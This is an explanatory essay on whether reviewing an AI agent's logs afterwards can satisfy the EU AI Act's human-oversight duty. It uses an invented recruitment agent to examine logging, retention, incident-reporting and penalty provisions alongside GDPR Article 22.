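# Automatic logging and after-the-fact review as human oversight of AI agents

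## AI agents, logs and human oversight

Human oversight of an AI system means that people monitor what the system does and step in when something goes wrong. Automatic logging means that the system records events as it runs. The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires both for AI systems in certain sensitive uses, such as hiring, with logging covered by Article 12 and oversight by Article 14. An AI agent can act faster than any person can follow, which leaves little room for live supervision, but people can read the log of its actions later. Some people therefore argue that reading the log afterwards should count as the oversight.

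### What an AI agent does

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions in other software, with little or no human approval of each step. The AI Act has no separate category for agents, but it regulates AI systems in general, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) finds that an agent meets every element of the Act's definition of an AI system. According to the paper, agents differ from other AI systems in that they break a goal into sub-tasks, use outside software, carry out the steps in between without approval for each, change things outside themselves (files, databases, other people's inboxes) and adjust their plans to the results.

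An AI agent, unlike a chatbot that only answers, can use other software. A tool call is a single request by the agent to that software, such as to send an email or change a database. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that generates text and can't carry out these requests itself. The developer therefore gives the model a list of tools and a format for requesting them. When the model generates a request in that format, an ordinary program around the model carries it out and returns the result to the model as text. The model then generates its next request. The cycle can repeat without further human input until the model generates a closing message or something stops the program.

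### A hiring agent at 40 decisions a minute

The example used from here on is invented. A logistics company has 2,400 applications for supervisor posts and has bought an agent from a software firm to handle them. Under the AI Act, the software firm is the provider because it developed the system and supplies it under its own name, and the logistics company is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority.

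A recruiter gives an AI agent a single instruction to score the new applications against the job description and reject everyone below 60 out of 100. For each applicant, the agent opens the application, looks up the job requirements and writes a score into the applicant database. If the score is below 60, it also changes the applicant's status to "rejected" and sends an email, so each rejection takes five tool calls. At 40 decisions a minute, the agent can make ten rejections, with fifty tool calls, in fifteen seconds and process 2,400 applications in an hour. A recruiter who spent two minutes on each application would need 80 hours. To keep up with the agent, the company would need 80 recruiters reading at once, enough to score the applications without it.

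Real deployments come close to this example. Nannini and colleagues include among their common types of agent a recruitment agent that screens CVs, ranks candidates, schedules interviews and drafts rejection emails. They class it as a high-risk AI system, a category subject to the Act's logging and oversight duties. Unlike the invented agent, which sends the rejection, theirs drafts it, so a person can review it first. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the date when the high-risk rules start to apply to hiring systems, so employers have about a year to work out what the oversight duty means for them.

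Some of the agent's actions are easier to reverse than others. The company can fully correct a wrong score if nobody has acted on it yet. A rejection email is harder to reverse, though the company can write again and reconsider the application, which helps if the post is still open and the applicant has not taken another job. If the agent emails a stranger an applicant's CV, with a home address and date of birth, the company cannot undo the disclosure. It can still ask the stranger to delete the file, tell the applicant what happened and pay compensation.

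### The log and the agent's own account

A log is a time-ordered record of events that a system produces automatically as it runs. The entry for one of the rejections might give the time (09:14:07), the tool (send email), the applicant's number, the template and the mail server's reply. In a typical design, the program around the model writes this entry when the call goes through, regardless of what the model later writes about it.

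An agent's explanation of a decision differs from a log entry recording it. If the recruiter asks the agent why it rejected applicant 417, the same model that produced the score will generate an answer, perhaps that the applicant had too little experience of managing a team. The answer may well be right, but the model generates it on request, possibly days later, and nothing in the process ties it to whatever actually brought the score down to 41. If the explanation is stored in the log, the log is evidence that the agent produced those words at that time, but not that they are true.

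A log entry shows what happened and when, but often not why, so reviewers may be tempted to rely on explanations. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) propose that the person in charge review both the logs and the system's justifications for its choices. That seems sensible as long as the reviewer distinguishes between the two.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity aimed at mitigating risk, in which people monitor a system and intervene when they judge it necessary. Overseers may use system logs, among other things, for monitoring. On this definition, a log is not oversight by itself, and a log that nobody opens contributes nothing to oversight. The definition doesn't specify when someone has to read the log, so a recruiter could watch the entries arrive on a screen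 or read them days later.

### Before, during and after

People can oversee a system before, during and after its use. Before the hiring agent starts, the company can set the threshold, restrict emails to a fixed template and deny the agent permission to attach files. While it runs, a recruiter can watch the agent, approve its actions or stop it. Afterwards, someone can review what it did, correct scores, reopen applications, compensate people and change the settings for the next batch.

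The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which enforces data protection rules within the EU's own institutions, divides oversight in much the same way, into design, real-time monitoring and audits after the decision. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) treats real-time oversight as the kind that can matter most, because a person can still step in before the output takes effect. The document expressly offers no legal interpretation, so its view is about what works and does not settle what the Act requires.

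AI agents are hardest to oversee while they are running. Baum and colleagues divide an agent's run into specification, action and inspection, and map onto these phases a scheme by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who studied how people supervise automated machinery. In Sheridan's scheme, a supervisor plans the task, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes, and learns from the result. Planning and teaching belong to specification, before the agent acts, and learning belongs to inspection, afterwards. Monitoring and intervening belong to the action phase, and the more a machine does by itself, the less a person can do of either without defeating the purpose of the automation. Baum and colleagues give the example of an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence and handles dozens of items an hour, compared with 2,400 for the hiring agent. If the research leader reviewed every item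 live, the agent's work would again become a series of individually approved decisions.

The point at which a person oversees an agent also determines what they can see. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example of a user who approves an agent's high-level plan and so cannot catch an error in the details of one call. The recruiter who approved "reject everyone below 60" could not have known that one of the emails would carry the wrong attachment.

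Real-time control is a person's ability to block, change or stop an agent's action before or while it happens. After-the-fact review is a person's examination of the record of actions an agent has already taken. As Baum and Laux (2026) point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, the difference depends on whether a person can intervene before the output takes effect. If a company holds an agent's rejection emails to job applicants until five o'clock and a recruiter deletes a dozen of them at four, the recruiter is exercising real-time control, even though the agent settled on its scores hours earlier. If an email is sent at 9:14 and the recruiter opens the log at 9:15, that is after-the-fact review. Similarly, when an agent asks for permission after it has already committed an irreversible action, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls the request notification rather than control.

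### In the loop and on the loop

Much of the debate relies on two older phrases, "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", which people use loosely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation the human prevents unintended harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons the human authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning the human's responses help to train the model. With AI agents, all three roles fall to the ordinary user, who becomes the agent's overseer, perhaps without noticing, by answering its requests for approval as it works.

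Baum and Laux draw a clearer distinction. A human is in the loop when no decision can be made without that person's contribution, and on the loop when the system produces decisions by default while the person watches and can step in. They compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. The difference matters when the person is away, even though it can look trivial on a screen. In one version of the hiring software, a rejection goes out only when the recruiter clicks "approve", so none go out while the recruiter is away. In another, a rejection goes out after ten minutes unless the recruiter clicks "cancel", so the software keeps rejecting people in the recruiter's absence.

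A person in the loop does not always give more protection. A recruiter who clicks "approve" 40 times a minute is formally in the loop, but has a second and a half for each applicant and isn't judging any of them. Partly for this reason, Baum and Laux read Article 14 as calling for someone on the loop, meaning a person outside the chain of decisions whom the organisation has prepared to monitor the system and who can intervene.

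Baum and Laux's taxonomy partly supports an employer's reliance on logs. It counts a person who reads daily logs or carries out weekly audits as on the loop, in what they call the asynchronous mode. This person influences how the system will treat later applicants, but acts too late to affect the logged decision. Baum and Laux also say that holding the right position is typically necessary for meeting a legal standard but never enough by itself, since the person also needs the information, ability and authority to use that position. Some writers use "human over the loop" for people who set a system's objectives and review its aggregate performance. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), this arrangement scales but detects harm to individuals late.

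### Whether reading the log can be the oversight

Organisations can combine these positions, as in a hiring example from Gaube and colleagues. An AI system scores recorded job interviews. A hiring manager judges whether each applicant's score is fit to use, a technician watches for trouble across groups of applicants, and a compliance officer decides whether reported problems amount to unfairness. Gaube and colleagues warn that errors could still be missed because there are many applicants and little time for real-time oversight. In writing down the roles, they also noticed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the job to the other.

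At 40 decisions a minute, the technician and the compliance officer can still do their work because they deal in patterns and reports, but the hiring manager cannot. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes human approval of each action as "impossible by construction" when an agent plans and acts across a long task. The company could slow the agent to a reader's pace, but it would then lose most of the benefit of using it.

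The wording of Article 14 does not clearly settle whether reading the log later counts as the required oversight if no person can follow 40 decisions a minute. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes the article as requiring that people can oversee AI systems "during the period in which they are in use". That period could mean the hour in which the agent works through the pile or the months for which the company keeps using it.

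There are three main views on whether reviewing an AI agent's log after it acts can count as human oversight. The first is that it can, provided that a competent person reads the log and acts on it. The second is that it cannot, because people must be able to intervene while the agent acts. The third divides the work between runtime checks and people who review the log afterwards. Runtime checks are software that allows each action the agent attempts, blocks it or refers it to a person before it takes effect.

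## What the EU AI Act requires to be recorded and kept

After-the-fact review depends on logs, which the EU AI Act requires only for high-risk AI systems. The provider of such a system must build in the ability to record events. The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, and both must monitor how the system performs. These duties don't apply to providers or deployers of AI agents used in hiring until December 2027, and some agents already on sale by then may be exempt.

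### When an agent is high-risk

A system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI systems that are products, or safety components of products, if the product falls under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I and needs an assessment by an outside body. Article 6(2) covers systems that the provider intends for a use listed in Annex III, whose eight areas include education, policing and employment. Point 4(a) of Annex III covers recruitment, including filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, which is what the hiring agent does.

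The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret these rules and reject two arguments that a company with an agent might make.

In the Commission's view, involving a person does not affect whether a system falls under Annex III, because it does not change what the system is for. The draft gives the example of a tool that ranks candidates for recruiters, which it classes as high-risk even though the recruiters remain free to override it. The logistics company therefore can't take its agent out of the category by having a recruiter click "approve" on each rejection.

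The other argument, that an agent is only a set of harmless parts, fails under the European Commission's draft where the parts' joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. The Commission would assess such split systems as a whole, and the draft extends this to agentic systems whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. A program that sends a template email to everyone marked "rejected" does very little by itself, but it would share the classification of the agent it belongs to. The draft is not quite consistent, because a later paragraph, read literally, denies exemptions to any component of an agentic system, whatever the system is for. The narrower version makes more sense, since the draft elsewhere leaves exemptions open for functions that are genuinely separable.

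Under Article 6(3), a provider can claim one of those exemptions if the system only performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment. Software that converts CVs into a standard format could qualify, but according to the draft, software that scores applicants could not, because a score influences what happens to them next. No system that profiles people can be exempt. Profiling means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate things such as people's performance at work, so an agent that scores 2,400 people on their suitability for a job is profiling them.

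Many employers will give a general-purpose agent access to the applicant database and tell it what to do, rather than buy a hiring agent. If the maker markets such an agent for all kinds of work and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat it as intended for those uses too. An exclusion in the terms of service would not change this if the marketing contradicted it. If the maker has clearly excluded hiring and the employer uses the agent for hiring anyway, the employer has changed its intended purpose. Under Article 25(1), the employer then becomes the provider and has to make sure that the system can keep logs. The original maker must normally help a new provider with documentation and technical access, but not if it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one, so an employer who ignores the exclusion would have no right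 to that help.

The European Commission published its draft guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May 2026. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), a law firm's briefing, gives 23 July as the last day for comments. Secure Privacy, a vendor of compliance software, reports that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, but none appears to be out as of early December. The final version won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. It also won't explain the logging duties, because it deals only with classification. The Commission plans separate guidelines on the duties themselves.

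### The dates now in force

The high-risk rules start to apply on 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026, the date many web pages still give. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026, appeared in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws, on 24 July, and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

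The lawmakers' main reason was that the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. Companies that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European Parliament counts one such standard, on quality management, published by October 2026 and says the rest are still in development.

The amending regulation did not change the wording of Articles 12, 13, 19, 21, 26 and 73, so an older guide may describe these duties correctly but give the wrong starting dates. The regulation formally postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules and most of the logging duties. Article 72 on monitoring and Article 73 on incident reports are in a different chapter, which began to apply on 2 August 2026. But they concern only high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems does not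 apply yet. The sensible reading is that providers of hiring agents need not comply with them until December 2027 either.

Some agents may stay outside the rules for longer. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before the starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to a recital of the European Union's amending regulation, the relevant date is when the first unit of that type and model went on sale. If the software firm sells its first hiring agent in November 2027 and the logistics company buys an identical one in 2028, neither has to meet the logging duties for it. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the systems' design does not change.

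This may not be worth much for agents, because developers often replace the underlying model or add tools. The recitals of the 2024 Act treat a significant change as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification". A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A system sold before the rules began may never have had such an assessment, so the test is hard to apply to it. Companies and regulators will probably disagree about whether replacing the model counts as a significant change.

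### What the system must be able to record

Paragraph 1 on the European Commission's *Article 12* page says a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. This is a design requirement that the provider must meet, which in the hiring case is the software firm.

"Lifetime" here refers to how long the system must be able to record events, not how long anyone keeps the logs. Article 12 also does not require the logistics company to leave logging switched on. That duty arises only indirectly, from Article 26(1), which requires deployers to use the system according to the provider's instructions. A careful provider will include the requirement in those instructions or design the system so that logging can't be switched off.

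Paragraph 2 concerns what the log is for. The system must be traceable to a degree that suits its intended purpose, and so must be able to record events relevant for:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or may undergo a substantial modification;
- the provider's monitoring of the system after sale, under Article 72; and
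- the deployer's monitoring of the system in use, under Article 26(5).

The provider has to work out which events these are. The hiring agent's log should include each applicant's score and outcome, because nobody could spot discrimination without them. A reviewer would also need to know the model version and the recruiter's threshold to notice a modification. The logistics company would need to see which emails went out and which calls failed. These are inferences from the three purposes, so a software firm that recorded less would not be breaking an explicit rule, though it might find its choice hard to defend.

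Only paragraph 3 of Article 12 lists fixed contents, and it applies only to remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Those systems must at least record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The hiring agent does not identify people this way, so Article 12 prescribes no specific fields for its log. The log does not have to show whether a recruiter looked at a rejection, or which recruiter did. An employer who wants to rely on after-the-fact review will have to record the reviews as well as the agent's actions.

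Article 12 requires a log of relevant events, but it sets no format and does not mention tamper-evident logs, meaning logs built so that later changes to them can be detected. Compliance guides and sales pages for logging software sometimes misstate it as a duty to keep an unalterable record of every decision. The traceability requirement can reasonably be read to imply some protection, because a log that anyone can edit does not reliably show how the system was working. Article 15, on cybersecurity, may also be relevant, since it requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. But the software firm and the logistics company are not unauthorised outsiders, and either might have a motive to change an entry after a complaint. A buyer who wants a tamper-evident log should ask for one in the contract.

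Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use. Where relevant, these must describe the mechanisms that let the deployer properly collect, store and interpret the logs. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring that a deployer be able to understand the log. If the hiring agent rejects three quarters of the 2,400 applicants, its log for that hour will contain 10,800 tool calls. The recruiter needs to know where to find them, how to export them, and whether an empty score field means that the applicant scored zero or that the agent failed to open the application.

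### Who keeps the logs and who can demand them

The retention duties are nearly identical for the two companies. The provider (under Article 19) and the deployer (under Article 26(6)) must keep the automatically generated logs for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months. Other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can change this requirement. Financial institutions subject to internal governance rules under EU financial services law, such as a bank using the same hiring agent, must keep the logs as part of the documentation they already maintain under that law.

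Six months is a minimum, and the appropriate period may well be longer. Neither article specifies when the six months begin. The natural reading is that they run separately for each log entry, so the record of a rejection sent on 10 January 2028 must be kept until at least 10 July 2028. The ten-year period in Article 18 applies to technical documentation, such as the description of how the provider designed and tested the system, and does not cover logs.

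Each duty covers only logs controlled by the company it applies to, which can be a serious limitation with agents. If the software firm runs the agent on its own servers, it holds the log of tool calls, and the logistics company may have only a summary page to keep. If the logistics company runs the agent on its own machines, it holds the log, and the software firm may have almost nothing to keep. A third company may supply the language model and hold a record of the text the model received and generated, although it is neither the provider nor the deployer of the hiring agent.

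The amended Article 25(4) partly deals with this. The provider and its suppliers of models, tools and services must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs in order to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. The paragraph does not help the deployer, so a logistics company that plans to review the agent's log should confirm before buying that it will have access to the log.

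Under Article 21, the provider must give a competent authority access to the logs it controls if the authority makes a reasoned request. Article 21 does not mention deployers, who have only a more general duty in Article 26 to cooperate with the authorities. Since the 2026 amendments, some public bodies, such as those that enforce equality law, can also request documentation kept under the Act from the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. Where necessary, the regulator must obtain it from the provider or the deployer. Raw logs probably count as documentation, though the amended article does not mention them. None of these provisions gives a rejected applicant a right to see the log.

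When one company or corporate group develops both the agent and the general-purpose model it runs on, the provider normally answers to the AI Office, part of the Commission, rather than a national authority. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, the AI Office can order a company to retain all data the Office considers necessary to assess compliance, so it could stop the company from deleting logs after six months. The software firm in the invented case uses another company's model, so it answers to a national authority, as does the logistics company.

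### Who has to look at the logs

Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor the system's operation on the basis of the instructions for use and, where relevant, to pass information to the provider. If the logistics company has reason to think the agent may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the software firm and the regulator without undue delay and stop using the agent. Article 72 requires the provider to have a monitoring system that actively and systematically collects, documents and analyses performance data, from deployers or other sources, for as long as the AI system exists. The Commission must publish guidance on the provider's monitoring plan, with a template, by 2 September 2027.

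Neither article requires a person to read every log entry. At ten seconds each, the 10,800 tool calls from one hour of the agent's work would take 30 hours to read. The logistics company could comply by comparing rejection rates between groups, checking a sample of decisions and following up complaints, if this matched the instructions.

The Act also expects people to use the logs to find out how a system is behaving, not just store them. Article 26(5) calls for monitoring by the deployer and Article 72 calls for analysis, and a company that never looks at what its agent has done is doing neither. The deployer's monitoring is also one of the three purposes for which Article 12 requires logging. It is harder to say whether reviewing logs after the fact also meets the separate duty of human oversight in Article 14.

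The reference to the instructions gives the provider considerable influence over what its customers must do. If the software firm writes that a recruiter should check one rejection in twenty every week, the logistics company has a concrete task and a regulator can ask whether the company did it. If the firm writes that customers should "monitor performance regularly", almost any monitoring would satisfy the instruction. The firm also has a reason to ask for little checking, because it wants to sell a product that saves labour.

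### Incident reports

Some of what a reviewer finds in a log will have to be reported to a regulator. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the whole Act, includes the definition of a serious incident. The term covers a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A hiring agent could easily cause a serious incident of this last kind by breaching the ban on discrimination.

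Suppose a recruiter reads the log in March 2028 and finds that the agent has been marking down everyone over 55. EU law prohibits age discrimination in access to employment, so unless the agent's scoring can be justified, this looks like a serious incident. Under Article 26(5), the logistics company must immediately inform first the software firm, then any importer or distributor and the regulator.

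The software firm has its own duty under Article 73 to report to the regulator in the country where the incident occurred. It must do so as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after the firm or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or for a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in several member states. The two-day limit could apply to an incident at a company that uses one agent to recruit across Europe. The firm may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

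After reporting, the provider must investigate. During the investigation, it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For an agent, this could mean delaying a change to the model or its instructions that would fix the fault. The logistics company can switch the agent off in the meantime to prevent further harm.

The outer deadlines all depend on someone becoming aware of the incident. If nobody looks at the logs and no applicant complains, the 15 days may never begin. The logistics company would then be breaching its duty to monitor, but that is harder for a regulator to prove than a missed deadline. The Commission has prepared guidance on what counts as a serious incident and when a provider becomes aware of one, which Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists as a draft.

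### Fines

Article 99(4) sets a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It applies to breaches of the deployer's duties in Article 26, which include monitoring the system and keeping its logs, and of the provider's duties in Article 16, which include those in Articles 12, 13 and 19. A logistics group with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million for deleting its logs too early. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, and the 2026 amendments extended this rule to somewhat larger firms known as small mid-caps. Giving a regulator incorrect, incomplete or misleading information carries a separate maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, which could also apply to a company that alters a log before handing it over.

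Article 99(4) does not list Articles 72 and 73, so if the software firm fails to report a serious incident, its penalty depends on national law. A deployer that fails to report the same incident faces the €15 million maximum, because its reporting duty is in Article 26, which Article 99(4) does list. The European Union has closed this gap for providers supervised by the AI Office, which can fine them up to the Article 99(4) maximum for breaches of unlisted provisions. A model developer that sells its own hiring agent could therefore pay up to 3% of its turnover for an unreported incident, while a competitor building on someone else's model might pay much less, a difference that is hard to justify.

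### Agents outside the high-risk categories

Most agents are not high-risk, including those that write software, book travel or answer customers' questions about deliveries. The AI Act does not require a company using such an agent to create logs or to keep them for any length of time. Data protection law still applies to any personal data the agent handles.

A few duties remain. Article 4 requires providers and deployers of all AI systems to take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who work with them, but since the 2026 amendments it expressly does not require them to guarantee any particular level of literacy. The prohibitions in Article 5 apply to every system. The transparency rules in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026 and were not affected by the postponement, according to the law firm Cobalt. They require providers to design agents that deal directly with people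 so that those people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. If an agent generates text or images, the provider must also mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable way, with some exceptions. Agents on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule.

A provider that relies on one of the exemptions in Article 6(3) must document its reasons before the system goes on sale and register the system in an EU database. Lawmakers simplified the registration in 2026 but kept it. A regulator can learn from these records why the provider thinks the system is harmless, but not what the system has done.

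The Act's logging duties therefore depend on what an agent is for, and very little on how much it can do. The agent in Baum and colleagues' example manages a research leader's correspondence, so it could send a confidential document to the wrong person or commit the research leader to something in writing. The Act doesn't require anyone to keep a log of it unless its work falls under one of the uses in Annex III. But a much simpler program that only scores CVs has to be able to keep a log.

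## The case for counting after-the-fact review as human oversight

On the view defended here, the oversight is the reviewing, not the log. *Agentic process evidence* treats log-keeping and Article 14 as separate duties, and *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a well-structured record can be evidence of oversight but does not discharge the duty. The reviewer is a competent person who reads the log regularly, reverses the agent's mistakes, and changes or stops the agent when necessary. At the logistics company, a recruiter would spend Friday on the week's rejections, reopen the applications that the agent misjudged, and correct its settings before Monday.

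### What Article 14 allows

The current text of Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, helps the case for counting after-the-fact review as human oversight. Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", so no single form of oversight fits every system. The provider can build measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A software firm could therefore specify a weekly review for its customers to carry out.

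Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable the overseers to do, and qualifies the whole list with the words "as appropriate and proportionate". The logistics company could argue that paying 80 recruiters to keep up with one agent is disproportionate when it can correct most of the agent's mistakes within days.

Point (d) of that list includes the ability to "disregard, override or reverse" an output. A recruiter can disregard a score before anyone acts on it, but a rejection has to exist before the recruiter can reverse it. If oversight had to stop once an output took effect, "reverse" would add little to "override".

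These arguments are not decisive. Autonomy and risk, both factors in paragraph 3, can raise the requirement as well as lower it. An agent that rejects people without anyone's approval is highly autonomous, and the people it rejects may lose a job. The word "reverse" also supports the case less than it seems to, because a recruiter can't unsend an email the way they can reverse a score.

Point (d) applies "in any particular situation", so a review that satisfies it has to examine individual cases and not only averages. *Human oversight of AI systems*, an article in the legal newsletter In Principle, describes a review that looks only at averages, for a system that decides on salary increases. The overseers check that the system keeps to a set level of parity and do not analyse individual decisions. At the logistics company, such a review could show that the agent rejects too many older applicants,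 but not which of them to call back.

Paragraph 1 is a bigger obstacle, since it requires that people can oversee the system while it is "in use". Baum and Laux distinguish the deployer's runtime, when the system is processing inputs and producing outputs (such as the hour the hiring agent spends on the pile), from the provider's runtime, which lasts from the system's launch until its withdrawal. A Friday review falls outside the deployer's runtime but within the provider's, so it would be in time if "in use" covers the longer period. But Baum and Laux don't claim to be interpreting the Act's terms, and a court could easily prefer the shorter period.

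The Act's history gives the view some support. In 2020, a year before proposing the Act, the Commission gave examples of what human oversight might involve. In one, an AI system refuses a credit card application with immediate effect and a person can review the refusal afterwards. In another, only a person may reject an application for social security benefits. Article 14 as adopted contains neither example, but the Commission evidently once regarded later review as a possible form of oversight for some decisions, though not all.

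### Being able to override

Bauer (2026) argues in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that Article 14 requires that a person be able to override the system, not that a person be present. Bauer runs a compliance advisory firm, and the paper is mainly about penalty clauses in contracts, but this reading fits the text of Article 14. Paragraph 4 lists the abilities an overseer must have, and none of them amounts to checking every output before it takes effect. Paragraph 5 does require such a check for certain biometric identifications, which two people must confirm before the deployer acts on them.

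A person who is present may not provide much protection. Bauer cites a study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output, accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that sending every action to a human reviewer would satisfy the letter of Article 14 while defeating its purpose. That paper only partly supports the case for after-the-fact review, because its model of meaningful oversight is a person who approves or rejects a proposed action before it happens.

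After-the-fact review can also be fairer to the overseer. Nannini and colleagues cite the legal scholar Melanie Fink's warning that an overseer can become a "liability sponge", who takes the blame for failures they could not realistically have prevented. A recruiter who must approve 40 rejections a minute is in that position. Giving the recruiter a whole day to review a sample makes the job manageable, as long as the company doesn't blame them for every rejection outside the sample.

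A standard based on ability is hard to check. Bauer points out that the ability to override does not show in the system's output, and that it decays when the system is good, presumably because people get so little practice. Regulators and customers can see that the company assigned and trained someone, but that is little evidence that the person would catch a mistake. Article 26(2) also requires the deployer to give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but compliance with that is hard to prove too.

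After-the-fact review has an advantage because a company can test it. The company could add 20 deliberately wrong rejections to the recruiter's copy of the week's decisions, leaving the original log alone, and count how many the recruiter finds. A recruiter who finds only two is not overseeing much, even if they have been trained and certified. The company could run the same test on live approval, but a recruiter who spends a second and a half on each applicant would very likely miss most of the wrong rejections.

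More time does not fix every problem with human overseers. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, finds from empirical research that people are unreliable overseers and may lack competence or have harmful incentives. The recruiter who reads the log on Friday works for the company that bought the agent to save labour. If reopening applications creates work for colleagues and annoys a manager, the recruiter may be less inclined to do it.

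### Correcting decisions from outside

Baum and Laux make the argument about ability more exact. They call the role of a person in the loop constitutive and that of a person on the loop corrective. A person in a corrective role can change the process itself as well as its outputs. This matters for log review because a recruiter who rewrites the agent's instructions after discovering that it treats career breaks as inexperience has corrected the process, even if every rejection in the log stands.

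The corrective role comes in three versions, which differ in when the person acts:

- Synchronous: the person can intervene before an output takes effect.
- Asynchronous: the person reviews outputs periodically and adjusts how the system will behave in future.
- Anticipatory: the person sets limits before the system runs and revises them in the light of what it does.

Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone in a corrective role who is prepared and able to monitor the system and intervene so as to reduce its risks substantially. They set no threshold for "substantially" and admit that setting one is difficult. Someone who reviews the system weekly could meet this definition, but not if the reviews make little difference to its risks.

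Baum and Laux conclude that good supervision from outside a decision may protect people better than nominal approval within it. They argue in part that someone who must act for a process to work is part of that process, and may lack the distance to judge it. They cite experiments by Green and Chen in which algorithmic risk assessments changed the quality and fairness of people's decisions, sometimes for the worse, even though the decisions were formally theirs.

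Good supervision will naturally beat bad approval, so this comparison does not establish that a weekly review is as good as attentive live supervision. Baum and Laux themselves say that only a person in the synchronous role can change the decision at hand, while a person who reads logs changes later ones.

Later review can still correct a decision it did not prevent. A recruiter who reopens application 417 and replaces the rejection with a new decision has reversed an output under Article 14(4)(d). For that applicant, a reversal on Friday may be nearly as good as a correct decision on Tuesday, if the post is still open.

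Reviewers can also gradually lose their distance from the system. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who oversees a warning system in intensive care and gradually learns to judge danger in patients as the system does. Likewise, a recruiter who has read the agent's scores for a year might start to think that an application scored 41 deserves a 41. One remedy is for the recruiter to score a sample of applications before seeing the agent's scores, to reveal any disagreements.

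### Other laws that rely on later review

EU law already relies on later human review in data protection. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, Article 22(3) requires the organisation to at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A person can contest a decision only after it is made, so lawmakers accepted later human involvement as a safeguard for some serious decisions.

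Later review can also draw on information that is unavailable during live supervision. According to a podcast summary by Universiteit Leiden (2026), Fink thinks people are not great at double-checking the accuracy of algorithmic outputs but can give those affected the hearing they are entitled to. Applicant 417, for example, might write to explain that "site lead" meant running a warehouse with 30 staff. A recruiter watching the agent live would have had only the CV. Fink adds the condition that involving a person should not become an excuse to weaken other safeguards.

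But under the GDPR, this kind of review is a condition of an exception to the general rule that organisations should not make such decisions by automated means alone. The regulation's recitals give online recruitment without human intervention as an example of such a decision. The logistics company would have to show that automatic rejection is necessary for entering into an employment contract, or that applicants freely consented to it. Free consent is doubtful when applicants might fear that refusing would lose them the job. If the company can show neither, and no other law authorises the rejections, reviewing them on Friday will not make them lawful under the GDPR, even if it satisfies Article 14 of the AI Act.

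Adding a recruiter who clicks "send" may not solve this either. Baum and Laux note that the EU's Court of Justice held in the SCHUFA case that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. A score of 41 that in practice determines the outcome of an application might be one too.

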